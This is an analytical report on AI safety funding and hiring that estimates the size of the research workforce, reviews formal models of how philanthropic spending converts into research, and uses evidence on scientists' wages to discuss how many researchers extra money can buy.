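# Turning money into AI safety research: wages, hiring limits and absorptive capacity

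## Money, researchers and research effort are different quantities

AI safety research aims to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because people lose control of them. Some researchers test new models for dangerous abilities, while others study how models work internally or develop ways to supervise systems that may outperform their supervisors. Philanthropists, AI companies and governments fund the work. The field was tiny until about 2020 and has grown quickly since, but funding has recently grown much faster than the number of people working in it. The largest philanthropic funder expects to commit about six times as much in 2026 as it did in 2024. Employers complain that they cannot find staff, while training programs for aspiring researchers turn away thousands of applicants.

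METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests what new AI models can do, had 35 staff in August 2026 and offered salaries of up to $503,000. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed but that a shortage of people held it back, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. Coefficient Giving, the big funder, has plenty of proposals and expects to keep refusing good ones, but the head of its AI grantmaking writes in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. Coefficient Giving is also looking for people to fund through *Project Tailwind* (2026), an open call for founders of new safety initiatives.

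Applicants, by contrast, compete for few places. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with established researchers, drew about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers, according to its *Stream–applicant matching* (2026). That rate, about 5.5 percent, is high for the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organizations have published about hiring, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, written by a fellowship, describes rates below 5 percent as very common.

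These numbers overstate how many researchers are idle. A person who applies to ten programs can receive ten rejections, and not everyone who is rejected is ready to do research. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* separates "near misses", whom a program would have taken if it had room, from applicants who need more training, applicants who chose the wrong track, and long shots. Lack of room also doesn't explain every rejection, because *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have places for. The most likely explanation is that most applicants are junior, while employers want people who can work with little guidance, partly because the senior researchers who could guide the others are scarce.

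### Who pays and who does the research

Philanthropic funders make grants out of private fortunes. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money in AI safety. Nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research employ researchers and raise the money to pay them. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build the most capable systems and pay their own safety teams. Governments run institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, that test and study the companies' models. Training fellowships give newcomers a mentor and a research project for some months. MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, and Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows into its own program since early 2025.

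### How much money, how many people

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and field-building (recruiting, training and connecting people). It committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. More money may come from other donors. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their equity in the company, which listed in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

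Nobody knows the size of the AI safety workforce precisely. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists a reliable headcount for 2026 among the facts that still need to be published. The most detailed count, an organization-by-organization tally from September 2025, puts the total at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with about 600 in technical safety research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. An earlier estimate for 2022 was 300 and 100, respectively. By these estimates, the technical workforce doubled in three years, growing about 26 percent a year. A curve fitted to the years from 2010 to 2025 gives an annual growth rate of 21 percent.

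The figure of 1,100 is probably too low, because it leaves out many Chinese groups, as well as researchers who do relevant work without calling it AI safety. It is based on organizations' websites and guesses about how many of their staff work on safety. The count includes 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there said the number was closer to 18. Other entries may be too high. The count includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of them belonged.

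Safety staff at AI companies are even harder to count. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that four companies had about 373 safety staff, or 3.4 percent of their workforce, with around 200 of them at OpenAI. The 2025 count included 25 people at OpenAI. Hiring in the intervening months can hardly explain an eightfold gap, so the difference must come mainly from who was counted as working on safety.

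Longterm Wiki's *Safety Spending at Scale* (2026) gives the highest estimate, 2,000 to 3,500 full-time safety researchers in 2025. The wiki's own check found only partial support for this figure. The underlying source refers to a few thousand people working on major AI risks of any kind, which is a broader group. A reasonable single estimate is somewhat over a thousand in 2025, and perhaps two or three times that on a loose definition.

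The fellowships add to the uncertainty. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, around twice the 2025 count of the entire field. Some of these programs are short or remote, and no one has good figures on how many of their graduates stay in the field. If even a third took up safety research permanently, the old growth rates would be badly out of date.

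Coefficient Giving's total for 2025 comes to $585,000 for each of the 600 technical researchers. If the number of researchers has since risen by a quarter, the 2026 total comes to more than $1.3 million each. These figures are not salaries, since many of the 600 are paid by companies or governments, and much of the philanthropic money goes to computing, security or training. Grants also run for several years. Redwood's latest is for more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, is to get $68 million over three. Part of the increase may therefore reflect longer grants and bigger computing bills, but only a very large shift of that kind, or a very large undercount of new researchers, would explain a doubling of money per researcher in one year.

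### From capital to results

Five quantities connect a donor's fortune to safer AI systems. Capital is the wealth that funders could eventually devote to the field. Yearly spending is the part they pay out in a given year. Some of it goes on computers and offices, and the rest employs people. Research labor is the time those people spend on safety research, measured in researcher-years, where one researcher-year is one person working for a year. Effective research labor is that time weighted by the researchers' skill and by how well they are supervised and directed. If a bright graduate spends a year on a dead end that an experienced colleague would have spotted in a week, that year adds one researcher-year of research labor but almost no effective research labor. The last quantity is results, such as a better test for dangerous abilities or a method that makes a model reliably do what its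 users intend.

Funding can grow without adding researchers or research effort to the field. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, for Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving for rigorous research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend). The approval immediately raised commitments by $160 million, but the supply of research labor will change only as Irving hires. Anyone who comes to Resolution from another safety organization adds nothing to the field's researcher-years, although the move may well make that person's work more effective.

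A commitment is a promise to pay, so it belongs somewhere between capital and spending. A record year of commitments may lead to research two or three years later.

### Money keeps, time does not

Capital is a stock: an amount that exists at a moment. Spending and research labor are flows, amounts per year. Suppose a funder begins the year with capital K, spends S, earns a return r on the remainder and receives new donations D. Next year it begins with

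K′ = (1 + r)(K − S) + D.

A funder can save a dollar this year and spend it next year, with whatever return it has earned, but a researcher's time can't be saved. A researcher who spends 2026 in another job cannot work two years in 2027 to make up for it.

This is why money appeals to people who plan for distant dangers. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, pointed out that someone could turn an hour of work into money, invest it at a real return of a few percent, and buy twice as much labor two or three decades later. The money could then go to whichever problem had turned out to matter most. At the time, the median forecast in a survey of experts gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Coefficient Giving now has a team working on what to do if AI transforms the world within the next few years. Investment achieves little over so short a period.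 Three years at 5 percent adds 16 percent to a sum of money, and the work it could have funded during those years goes undone in the meantime.

Invested money can also lose value. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that several large safety funders have much of their wealth invested in AI, and asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost about 80 percent of their value. A commenter wondered whether the loss would matter so much, since money might be less useful to the field if AI had stalled.

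Skills and teams are stocks, like capital. Someone who learns to do safety research this year can still do it next year, and a team that works well together may continue to do so for a long time. But a funder cannot buy skills and teams as quickly as it can buy shares. Coefficient Giving observes that organizations need time to expand, hire and plan, and concludes that resources that reach them today are worth more than resources that arrive in two years.

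### Two kinds of diminishing returns

Suppose a funder doubles its spending and gets much less than double the results. The extra money may have bought little extra labor because it went into higher pay for people who already worked in the field. Or it may have bought plenty of labor, but the new researchers discovered less than earlier ones because the best questions had already been taken. People often call both problems "diminishing returns", and confusing them does some harm.

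A little notation keeps them apart. Write L(S) for the effective research labor that spending S buys, and R(L) for the results that labor L produces. A rule such as L(S) is a conversion function. The value of one more dollar is the product of two slopes:

dR/dS = R′(L) × L′(S).

L′(S) is the extra labor that one more dollar buys, and R′(L) is the extra result that one more unit of labor produces. Either can fall while the other stays constant.

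Suppose spending rises from $100 million to $200 million, effective research labor rises from 400 researcher-years to 600, and results, on some numerical scale, rise from 100 to 130. Because labor grew by only half, results would have reached just 150 even if each researcher-year had remained as productive as before. Results fell 70 points short of doubling, 50 because labor grew more slowly than spending and 20 because each researcher-year produced less. Someone who looked only at spending and results might attribute the whole shortfall to the field running out of good ideas.

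If a funder's money isn't bringing in more researchers, the funder can pay for training, look for people in other fields, or give organizations longer to hire. None of this helps much if researchers are getting in one another's way. Ord calls one form of this problem serial depth. Some research has to proceed in stages, just as builders must finish one story of a skyscraper before starting the next, so a large group working in parallel in the final year cannot replace a smaller group that started early. Ord was less sure of this effect than of the others in the essay, and did not know how many years' head start it would justify.

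This report counts poor supervision as a failure to buy labor, because the amount of effective research labor already depends on how well someone directs the work.

The rest of this report is about L(S), the labor that money buys. Four things limit it. Higher pay may not attract more researchers. An organization can hire only so fast before its work gets worse. The supply of senior researchers limits how many juniors can have a competent supervisor, and funders' staff can find and assess only so many grants in a year.

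## How formal models turn spending into research

Since 2015 a handful of researchers have built mathematical models to advise funders on how fast to spend. The models concentrate on when dangerous AI might arrive, how hard it will be to make safe, and what invested money earns in the meantime. They also need a function that converts spending into research, which the modelers have mostly specified in only a line or two. If that function is wrong, a model may still give sensible advice about saving while badly overstating how much research a large budget will buy.

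### Dollars or researcher-years

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, leaves the conversion out altogether. The essay asks whether safety work should prepare for human-level AI that arrives within two decades or for AI that arrives in the five decades after that. Cotton-Barratt reasons that nobody knows how hard either problem is, even to within a factor of ten, and that the chance of solving it therefore rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources it receives. Each doubling of resources adds about the same amount to the chance of success. The value of one more unit is then proportional to 1/r, where r is everything the problem receives before the deadline. This gives a simple comparison:

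value of early work / value of late work = (p₁/p₂) × (n₁/n₂) × (r₂/r₁).

Subscript 1 means the early problem and 2 the late one. The probability of facing each problem is p, and n measures how relevant today's work is likely to be to it. A few researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute guessed the three ratios, and their median guesses were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. These guesses made early AI much less likely but gave the late problem ten times the resources, so an extra unit of work on the early problem came out about 3.3 times as valuable as one on the late problem.

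Cotton-Barratt allows r to be measured in "(relevance adjusted) dollars or researcher-years". Since r appears only in a ratio, the two units give the same result if ten times the money buys ten times the researchers, but not otherwise. If labor instead grows as the square root of spending, ten times the money buys 3.2 times the researcher-years. An extra dollar is then still worth 3.3 times as much on the early problem, but an extra researcher-year is worth only 0.22 × 1.5 × 3.2, or about 1.05, times as much. A donor should therefore strongly favor the early problem, while a researcher choosing between the two should hardly care.

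The guesses introduce more error than the units, since the five answers for the resource ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30. Cotton-Barratt was also wary of the model itself and tried a second one, in which work today attracts more work later and the field grows exponentially by itself, without recruiters, teachers or a budget. In that model, the late problem is about 1.5 times as valuable as the early one.

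### One exponent for the whole conversion

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) explicitly models how money becomes research. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. In the model, a single funder holds all the money committed to AI safety, about $4 billion, and decides each year how much to spend on research, how much to spend on gaining influence over AI developers, and how much to invest. Research and influence accumulate as stocks, and the larger these stocks are when AGI arrives, the more likely AGI is to go well.

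If S is yearly spending on research and R is the stock of research, then

yearly growth of R = S^η × R^α + λR.

R contains technical knowledge, skilled researchers, and safe AI models ready for use, so training a graduate student and proving a theorem both increase R in the model. Cook and Corlouer measure R in units of effort, giving an expert's hour more weight than a novice's and excluding work that has become irrelevant.

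The exponent η sets how quickly the returns to extra spending diminish. At η = 1, twice the money would buy twice the research. Cook, who supplied the parameter values, chose 0.3. Doubling spending then multiplies research growth by 2^0.3, or 1.23, and doubling research growth takes about ten times the spending. Cook's 90 percent range for η runs from 0.1 to 0.6, so doubling the budget might add from 7 to 52 percent to research growth.

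With a low exponent, spending money in a burst also produces less research than spending the same amount steadily. Ignoring interest and decay, suppose $100 million a year for two years produces 2 units of research. Spending the whole $200 million in the first year would produce only 1.23 units.

The second exponent, α, describes how existing research affects the cost of more. It would be positive if a larger stock of research split the field's problems into parts that many people can tackle at once, or attracted better people. It would be negative if newcomers needed longer to catch up and progress came to depend on a few problems that only a few people can solve. Cook couldn't tell which effect was stronger and set α to 0, with a range from −1.5 to 1. When α is 0, R^α equals 1 whatever the size of R, so $100 million adds as much research in a field of ten people as in a field of ten thousand.

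The last parameter, λ, is nominally a rate of appreciation, but Cook made it negative because research goes out of date. Cook guessed that if AGI didn't arrive until 2050, between 1 and 30 percent of the research done on large language models by 2022 would still be useful. Cook appears to have settled on a value of −0.03, a loss of about 3 percent a year, though a misprint makes this uncertain.

The exponent of 0.3 therefore combines nearly everything that affects how much research a dollar produces: pay, hiring speed, supervision, grantmaking and the supply of easy problems. Cook did not try to separate the effect of wages from that of research itself, though evidence on pay can partly do so.

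The reasons Cook gives for 0.3 bear on only part of that list. Cook explains that with this value, the best 20 percent of spending accounts for about 60 percent of the growth in research. The suggested sources for a better estimate are citations, researchers' output, and readers' scores for posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field. All of these measure how unequal pieces of research are. A funder could use them to estimate how fast quality falls down a ranked list of projects, but not what happens to salaries when it tries to fund the whole list. Cook also reports giving each number at least five minutes' thought, and sometimes no more.

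Cook and Corlouer concede that the exponent η should change over time, but their model keeps it at 0.3 in every year. In 2022, funders seemed to lack both the capacity to vet proposals and large projects with high returns, shortages that might ease as grantmakers seeded new organizations. Cook and Corlouer mention letting η vary with the date, which would be easy, but capacity would then improve on schedule whether or not anyone had paid to build it. They also mention making returns depend on how much the funder spent the year before. This would have come close to what economists call an adjustment cost, a penalty for changing the size of a workforce quickly. They left out this second option because it would have made the model harder to use and perhaps impossible to solve.

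Without a penalty for rapid growth in spending, a funder in the model who jumps from $10 million to $300 million in a year gets as much research for the $300 million as one who has built up to it over a decade. Cook has since said that the model doesn't represent labor, only money, research and influence.

### What the model recommends

Cook and Corlouer's main recommendation was that funders spend faster. They estimated that funders were spending at most 3 percent of their AI safety capital a year. The best rate for the years to 2030 ranged from about 5 to 35 percent, depending on when AGI was likely to arrive and how hard safety would be. With even odds of AGI by 2040 and medium difficulty, the best rate was about 12 percent.

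Cook later replaced the single guesses with ranges for nearly all the parameters and looked for simple policies that did well across many random draws. The best constant spending rate was 4 to 6 percent a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8 percent until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards. These rates are much lower than 35 percent, though still above what funders were spending. Cook varied the parameter values but not the form of the equation, so the results can't show how the advice would change if hiring took time.

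The conversion parameters affect how soon to spend. A higher η, which means that returns diminish more slowly as spending grows, favors spending sooner. So does moving α away from zero in either direction. Cook and Corlouer expected this for research that many people can do in parallel, but were more surprised to find it for research that must be done in sequence. They left the explanation for later work.

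They also varied the size of the fortune. The model scores a plan by the probability that AGI goes well, discounted for other catastrophes and for delay. The score was 0.317 with the assumed $4 billion, 0.219 with half that amount, and 0.668 with ten times as much. The last figure deserves the most suspicion, because it assumes that the rule for converting millions into research still holds for a funder with $40 billion. A shortage of supervisors that hardly matters at $4 billion could become the main limit at $40 billion.

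### Spending at the last minute

The main results assume that AGI arrives without warning. In other runs, Cook and Corlouer give the funder a "fire alarm", meaning that the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive and rushes to spend. If the funder can spend 10 percent of its money over the final six months, the score is 36 percent higher than with no alarm. With a year's warning and 20 percent of the money, it is 56 percent higher.

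In the first case, somebody has to turn 10 percent of $4 billion, or $400 million, into research and influence in half a year. Cook expected research to respond poorly to money in such a period, since perhaps only a few highly skilled people inside the leading AI company would have the information and tools they needed. The research exponent therefore falls to 0.05, and doubling the emergency budget adds less than 4 percent to research growth. The 10 percent limit reflects doubts about whether the alarm is real, assets that are hard to sell, and slow transactions, but not the time it takes to find and train staff.

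The calculation also contains a mistake. Philip Trammell, an economist who models the timing of philanthropy, pointed out that the relative value of spending before and after the alarm depends on the unit of money. For example, if a research budget of $400 million a year is counted in millions, and the effect of existing research is set aside, ordinary spending produces 400^0.3 = 6.0 and emergency spending produces 400^0.05 = 1.35, about a fifth as much. If the same budget is counted in billions, ordinary spending produces 0.4^0.3 = 0.76 and emergency spending produces 0.4^0.05 = 0.96, so emergency spending becomes the more productive of the two.

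Cook accepted the criticism. It does not affect the main recommendations, because they involve no alarm, and counting in millions at least ensures that a lower exponent means a lower yield. But Cook had not recalculated the alarm results with a corrected method, and the 36 percent deserves little weight as an estimate of what late spending could achieve. The figure would be more plausible if AI systems could do the research by then. Cook and Corlouer allow for that possibility, in which case money would buy computing power. In other models, a lab divides its computing power between safety and its other work.

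### Building capacity and using it up

An appendix to the same work has an alternate model closer to the problem of hiring. In this model, the community has one stock of capacity, made up of people, skills, trust, some kinds of knowledge, and money. The community can let this stock grow or use some of it to produce work that helps immediately but soon loses its value. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) lists training, hiring and investing as ways to build capacity, and calls using it up "crunching".

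In the main model, a salary is spending, whereas in the alternate model, hiring is a form of saving. The recommended rates therefore conflict less than they appear to. With even odds of AGI by 2030, the recommended annual rate is 25 to 35 percent of capital in the main model and 5 to 10 percent of capacity in the alternate model. A funder could follow both by hiring heavily and having most new staff spend their first years learning and building teams. For later dates, the recommended use of capacity in the alternate model starts at no more than about 3 percent a year.

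This model better describes a field that needs time to prepare, but it combines very different things into one stock. Capacity grows by 40 percent a year at first, slowing toward 20 percent, whether it consists of a share portfolio or a group of experienced researchers. The model also assumes that using capacity destroys it. This is correct for money but mostly wrong for people, since a researcher who spends a year on urgent work is still there the next year and has probably improved. Cook partly acknowledges this, noting that many kinds of crunching may also build skills needed for a later crunch.

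### Separate stocks of money and people

If a social movement's money can double in a year but its membership cannot, the two need to be tracked separately. *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements* (Sempere, 2020) does this. It applies to any social movement with money and members, but its main example is effective altruism, whose donors fund much AI safety work. Trammell mentored the project.

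The movement has capital K and N members. N₁ of them do direct work, N₂ recruit, and N₃ earn money to donate. Each year the movement spends S₁ on direct work and S₂ on recruitment. The amount of direct work, W, depends on people and money together:

W = S₁^β × N₁^(1−β).

Sempere's examples set β to 0.5. Doubling the budget while the number of people stays the same multiplies W by 1.41, and doubling both doubles it. A separate formula turns work into benefit, with steeply diminishing returns. In the case Sempere simulates, doubling the work adds only 7 percent to the benefit. The model thus separates the difficulty of getting more work done from the declining value of that work, which Cook and Corlouer's 0.3 combines.

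Two equations, which modelers call laws of motion, govern how the stocks change:

yearly change in K = rK − S₁ − S₂ + wN₃

yearly change in N = −qN + b × (S₂^c × N₂^(1−c))^δ.

Capital grows with the investment return r and a donation of w from every earning member, and shrinks as the movement spends. Each year a fraction q of members leaves, set at 5 percent in the simulation. Recruiters use their budget to bring in new members, and b measures how easily people join.

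Wages enter the model only through w, which is set from outside it. Sempere sets w at $2,000 a year, 5 percent of a $40,000 salary, and has it rise by 3 percent a year along with the wider economy, regardless of how many people the movement wants. The first equation also has no salary for members who do direct work, who cost the movement only the donations they would otherwise have made. METR hires in a rather different labor market, with salaries of up to $503,000.

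In the recruitment equation, with δ at 0.44 and c at 0.5, doubling the recruitment budget brings in 16 percent more recruits, and doubling the number of recruiters as well raises that to 36 percent. To double the year's intake, the movement needs nearly five times as much of both. Fast growth is expensive in the model, as it is in real organizations. However, Sempere assumed diminishing returns to keep the mathematics under control. If recruits are cheap and can recruit others, the best plan becomes an almost instantaneous loop in which the movement takes over the world. Because the assumption was made for this reason, the value 0.44 is not evidence of how quickly a research group can hire.

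Sempere also assumes that recruitment gets 1 percent easier each year, which he thought matched experience, although economic growth might make it harder by giving people better alternatives. In the model, new members are as productive as old ones from the day they join.

### Balancing money and labor

On the best path, money and people have to satisfy

(S₁/N₁) × (1−β)/β = (S₂/N₂) × (1−c)/c.

When β and c are both 0.5, the rule reduces to equal spending per person in direct work and recruitment. If direct workers have $100,000 each and recruiters have $20,000 each, the movement would do better to shift money toward recruitment or people toward direct work. Sempere describes the rule as necessary but not sufficient, so a plan that follows it may still be poor.

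The reasoning is that a member who earns should do as much good by donating as by working directly. Otherwise, some members should switch. With β at 0.5, spending per direct worker should therefore equal w, the amount that one more earner could donate, which is $2,000 in Sempere's example. In AI safety, Coefficient Giving's expected commitments for 2026 exceed $1 million per technical researcher. By the same test, almost everyone able to do the research should do it, unless they could donate something like a million dollars a year. The value of β is only an illustration, and some of those commitments cover several years, but the gap is so wide that even sizeable corrections would not close it.

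Sempere's simulation nevertheless begins with nearly everyone earning money to donate. It starts with $10 billion and 100,000 members, and assumes that investments return 6 percent a year while the amount a member donates from a year of earning grows by only 3 percent. A $2,000 donation invested today grows to about $11,500 in thirty years. By then, a member donates about $4,850 from a year of earning, so the invested donation can replace a year of donations from 2.4 members and free them for direct work. Ord's case for turning hours into money relies on the same arithmetic.

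Sempere's result also assumes that members are equally good at everything at every date. But someone who writes commercial software for thirty years before turning to safety research has missed thirty years of learning how to do it. The model also has a very long horizon, with graphs that run from 100 years to 10,000. In the long run its membership grows by about 3 percent a year, however rich the movement is, while the technical AI safety workforce has recently grown by about 26 percent a year. Sempere's numbers are for a patient movement preparing for centuries of work, so they are a poor guide for a funder worried about the next few years.

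*A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (Sempere, 2021), a later version, changed the advice. It describes two variants, one of which lets the movement hire outsiders. If a patient movement can both hire outsiders and have members earn to donate, it eventually hires, and its own members do direct work or recruit. Earning to donate can still be worthwhile early on, when capital is short. The movement's size levels off, and nearly all of its spending eventually goes to either recruitment or direct work, depending on where money substitutes better for people.

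This reversed an argument Trammell had made in March 2020. Trammell had expected the ratio of money to people to fluctuate, so members who earned and invested would be ready when money became scarce again. The new results suggested that earning had become less valuable relative to direct work and would probably continue to lose relative value. The events of 2026 fit that view better than the earlier one. However, Sempere's model treats members as identical, and Sempere admits that people with unusually high earning power may be an exception. The model also omits research that makes later work more efficient.

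All of this assumes that money can speed up recruitment, though at a rising price. *movement building and investing to give later*, an online essay with a much simpler model, considers people whom money can't convert, because they come to care about the long-term future only through slow contact with others who already do. If there are many such people, a funder that waits may have more money but nobody new to spend it on. The essay therefore recommends investing only if later spending can still bring people in.

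None of these models contains a supervisor, and only Sempere's has an explicit wage.

| Model | Wages | Hiring speed | Supervision | Grantmaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt | None; dollars and researcher-years are interchangeable | No limit | None | None |
| Cook and Corlouer, main model | Merged into the exponent 0.3 | No penalty for a sudden jump in spending | Merged into the exponents | Merged into 0.3; vetting limits acknowledged but held constant |
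| Cook and Corlouer, alternate model | None | Capacity grows 40 percent a year, slowing toward 20 | None | None |
| Sempere, 2020 | Set outside the model, rising 3 percent a year | Faster recruitment costs more per recruit | None; all members are equally productive | None |

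## Wages: how many researchers an extra dollar buys

If a budget pays only for researchers' time, spending equals the average wage multiplied by the number of researchers. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, built an argument about US science policy on this identity. A research subsidy makes firms want more scientists, but if the number of scientists is fixed (a vertical supply curve), the whole subsidy turns into higher pay. If any number of researchers would work at the going wage (a horizontal supply curve), doubling the budget would buy twice the labor. The supply of AI safety researchers presumably falls between these two cases.

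### A supply curve for researchers

Suppose the number of researchers willing to work in the field at wage w is

N = A × w^e.

A sets the size of the field. The elasticity of labor supply is e: when pay rises by 1 percent, the number of researchers rises by about e percent. If everyone earns the same wage, spending is S = wN. Solving the supply curve for the wage gives w = (N/A)^(1/e), and putting that into the formula for spending gives

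S = A^(−1/e) × N^(1 + 1/e).

Headcount therefore rises as spending to the power e/(1+e), and the wage rises as spending to the power 1/(1+e). The slope of S with respect to N is the cost of one more researcher:

cost of one more researcher = w × (1 + 1/e).

Hiring one more researcher costs w for the newcomer's salary plus w/e for raises to everyone else. If 100 researchers earn $200,000 each and e is 0.5, attracting a 101st means raising pay by 2 percent, or $4,000, which costs $400,000 a year across the existing staff. With the newcomer's salary, the total is about $600,000 a year, although each researcher earns only $204,000.

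The table shows what happens to these 100 researchers when their budget doubles from $20 million to $40 million.

| Elasticity e | Researchers after doubling | Pay after doubling | Share of the new money that goes to the original 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 126 | $317,000 | 59% |
| 1 | 141 | $283,000 | 41% |
| 2 | 159 | $252,000 | 26% |
| 5 | 178 | $224,000 | 12% |

This result depends mostly on the assumption of equal pay. An employer who can pay a newcomer more without giving anyone else a raise avoids the w/e term, at least until colleagues learn about the difference. Spending on computers and offices matters less, because headcount follows the same rule as long as wages take a constant share of the budget.

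### Splitting the exponent of 0.3

Cook and Corlouer relate research directly to spending, with an exponent of 0.3. The supply curve makes it possible to divide that number into a part that concerns pay and a part that concerns research. If research grows as labor to the power ρ, then

0.3 = ρ × e/(1+e).

Many pairs of values fit. With e at 0.5, the pay part is one-third and ρ is 0.9, so returns to labor are nearly proportional. With e at 2, the pay part is two-thirds and ρ is 0.45, so returns to labor fall sharply. Doubling the budget adds 23 percent to research growth in both cases, but doubling the number of researchers adds 87 percent in the first and only 37 percent in the second. A funder who knew the first case was true would try hard to find people by means other than pay. In the second case, the funder would worry more about what the researchers worked on.

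Under this split, if e is 0.5, the exponent can't exceed one-third unless each additional researcher makes the others more productive. Cook's 90 percent range for the exponent extends up to 0.6, which would require either that e be at least 1.5 or that researchers be more productive in larger groups.

A raise attracts fewer researchers in its first months than it does after several years, because people need months or years to retrain, finish a degree, move country or leave a job. For this reason, David and Hall (2000) hold the number of research workers fixed in the short run in *Heart of Darkness*, a theoretical paper on how public and private research funding interact. They regard migration as the main way to add research workers quickly, apart from emergencies such as wartime mobilization.

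Suppose ρ is 0.9, and e is 0.5 in the year after a budget increase but 2 some years later. Doubling the budget then adds 23 percent to research growth at first and 52 percent once people have had time to respond. A model with a constant exponent of 0.3 leaves out this later increase. A funder should therefore announce higher pay well before it needs the researchers, and should expect little from a sudden burst of spending. If e is already 2 and the low exponent comes from a shortage of good problems, advance notice helps much less.

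### What research funding has done to scientists' pay

Nobody has estimated e for AI safety, so the best available guide is evidence on research funding in general. Most later work responds to Goolsbee (1998), *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*. Salaries make up most spending on research and development (R&D), and Goolsbee wanted to know how far federal money simply raised them. The study compared changes in government research spending with the wages of scientific personnel in the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey.

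Between 1980 and 1984, during a defense build-up, federal R&D spending rose by 11 percent as a share of GDP. Romer reports Goolsbee's estimates that this raised physicists' wages by 6.2 percent and aeronautical engineers' wages by 5 percent. If spending on each group also rose by 11 percent, e was about 0.7 for physicists and 1.1 for aeronautical engineers. These conversions are loose because the government was not the only employer and a defense build-up does not raise demand for every kind of scientist equally.

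For research workers as a whole, the effect seems to have been milder. Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of how effective R&D policy is may be 30 to 50 percent too high, because they count spending on raises as spending on research. If wages were the only cost, that would correspond to an e between 2 and 3.3. Federal money also raised scientists' wages at firms that received none of it, which displaced some private research.

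Later studies disagree about the size of the effect. Wolff and Reinthaler (2008), in *The effectiveness of subsidies revisited*, compared a panel of rich countries and found that subsidies raised business research spending by roughly 20 percent more than they raised research employment. If higher pay explained the whole gap, e was about 5. Thomson and Jensen (2010), in *The Effects of Public Subsidies on R&D Employment*, pointed out that the gap might instead reflect a shift in spending from staff to equipment. They also objected that the comparison left out tax incentives, which governments often use in place of grants.

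Lokshin and Mohnen (2013), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, studied Dutch firms from 1997 to 2004. When the share of research wages covered by the tax scheme rose by 10 percent, research pay rose by about 2 percent in the short run and 2.4 percent in the long run. If a temporary shortage of researchers had caused the raises, they should have shrunk as more people entered the field. They didn't, so some firms may have shared the benefit with their staff. Tavakoli's study of a Canadian research tax credit is consistent with this explanation, as it found that the gains went disproportionately to high-skill, older and long-tenured employees.

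However, comparisons between firms can miss a rise in wages. If all firms hire from the same pool, a subsidy to some of them raises pay at all of them, so subsidized firms pay no more than the rest. Thomson and Jensen therefore counted researchers across whole countries. The published version, *The Effects of Government Subsidies on Business R&D Employment* (2013), covers 25 countries. Employment responded slightly more to tax incentives than spending had in earlier studies, and Thomson and Jensen saw no sign that higher wages had seriously distorted those earlier results. This is the strongest evidence against Goolsbee, though it compares a new estimate for employment with other people's estimates for spending. It also doesn't measure skill, so we can't tell whether the added researchers were as good as the existing ones.

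Evidence on output also favors the optimists. In a recent review, *Tax Incentives for Research & Development*, Rao and Simcoe note that patents generally rise along with research spending, which would not happen if all the money went into raises. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) found that a 10 percent increase in government-financed research spending leads to a 5 to 6 percent increase in privately financed research spending. That increase alone is weak evidence of more hiring, since in David and Hall's model higher wages can push up private spending even as the number of private researchers falls. But Moretti and colleagues also found that the additional private research increased productivity, which higher wages alone would be unlikely to do.

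Differences in where new researchers could come from may explain much of the disagreement. *Pathways to Adjustment* compares two booms in demand for computer scientists and electrical engineers. The 1990s boom raised employment more and wages less than the 1970s boom, largely because more skilled workers lived abroad and more of them could immigrate. Romer found the same pattern in doctorates. From 1986 to 1995, the number of US citizens earning doctorates in natural science or engineering each year rose from about 8,000 to about 10,000, while the number of noncitizens doubled from 4,500 to 9,000.

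Senior AI safety researchers are probably more like physicists in 1980 than like the average business researcher in 25 countries. They are a small group with unusual skills, and demand for them has risen within a couple of years. An e of 0.5 to 1 seems reasonable for them over a year or two. Over five years, with recruits from machine learning, mathematics and other countries, an e of 2 or more is easy to believe.

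### Pay in AI safety

METR is still short of people despite offering salaries of up to $503,000. Coefficient Giving, a large funder, encourages its strongest grantees to consider how they could use more money, including for "higher salaries to compete for top talent".

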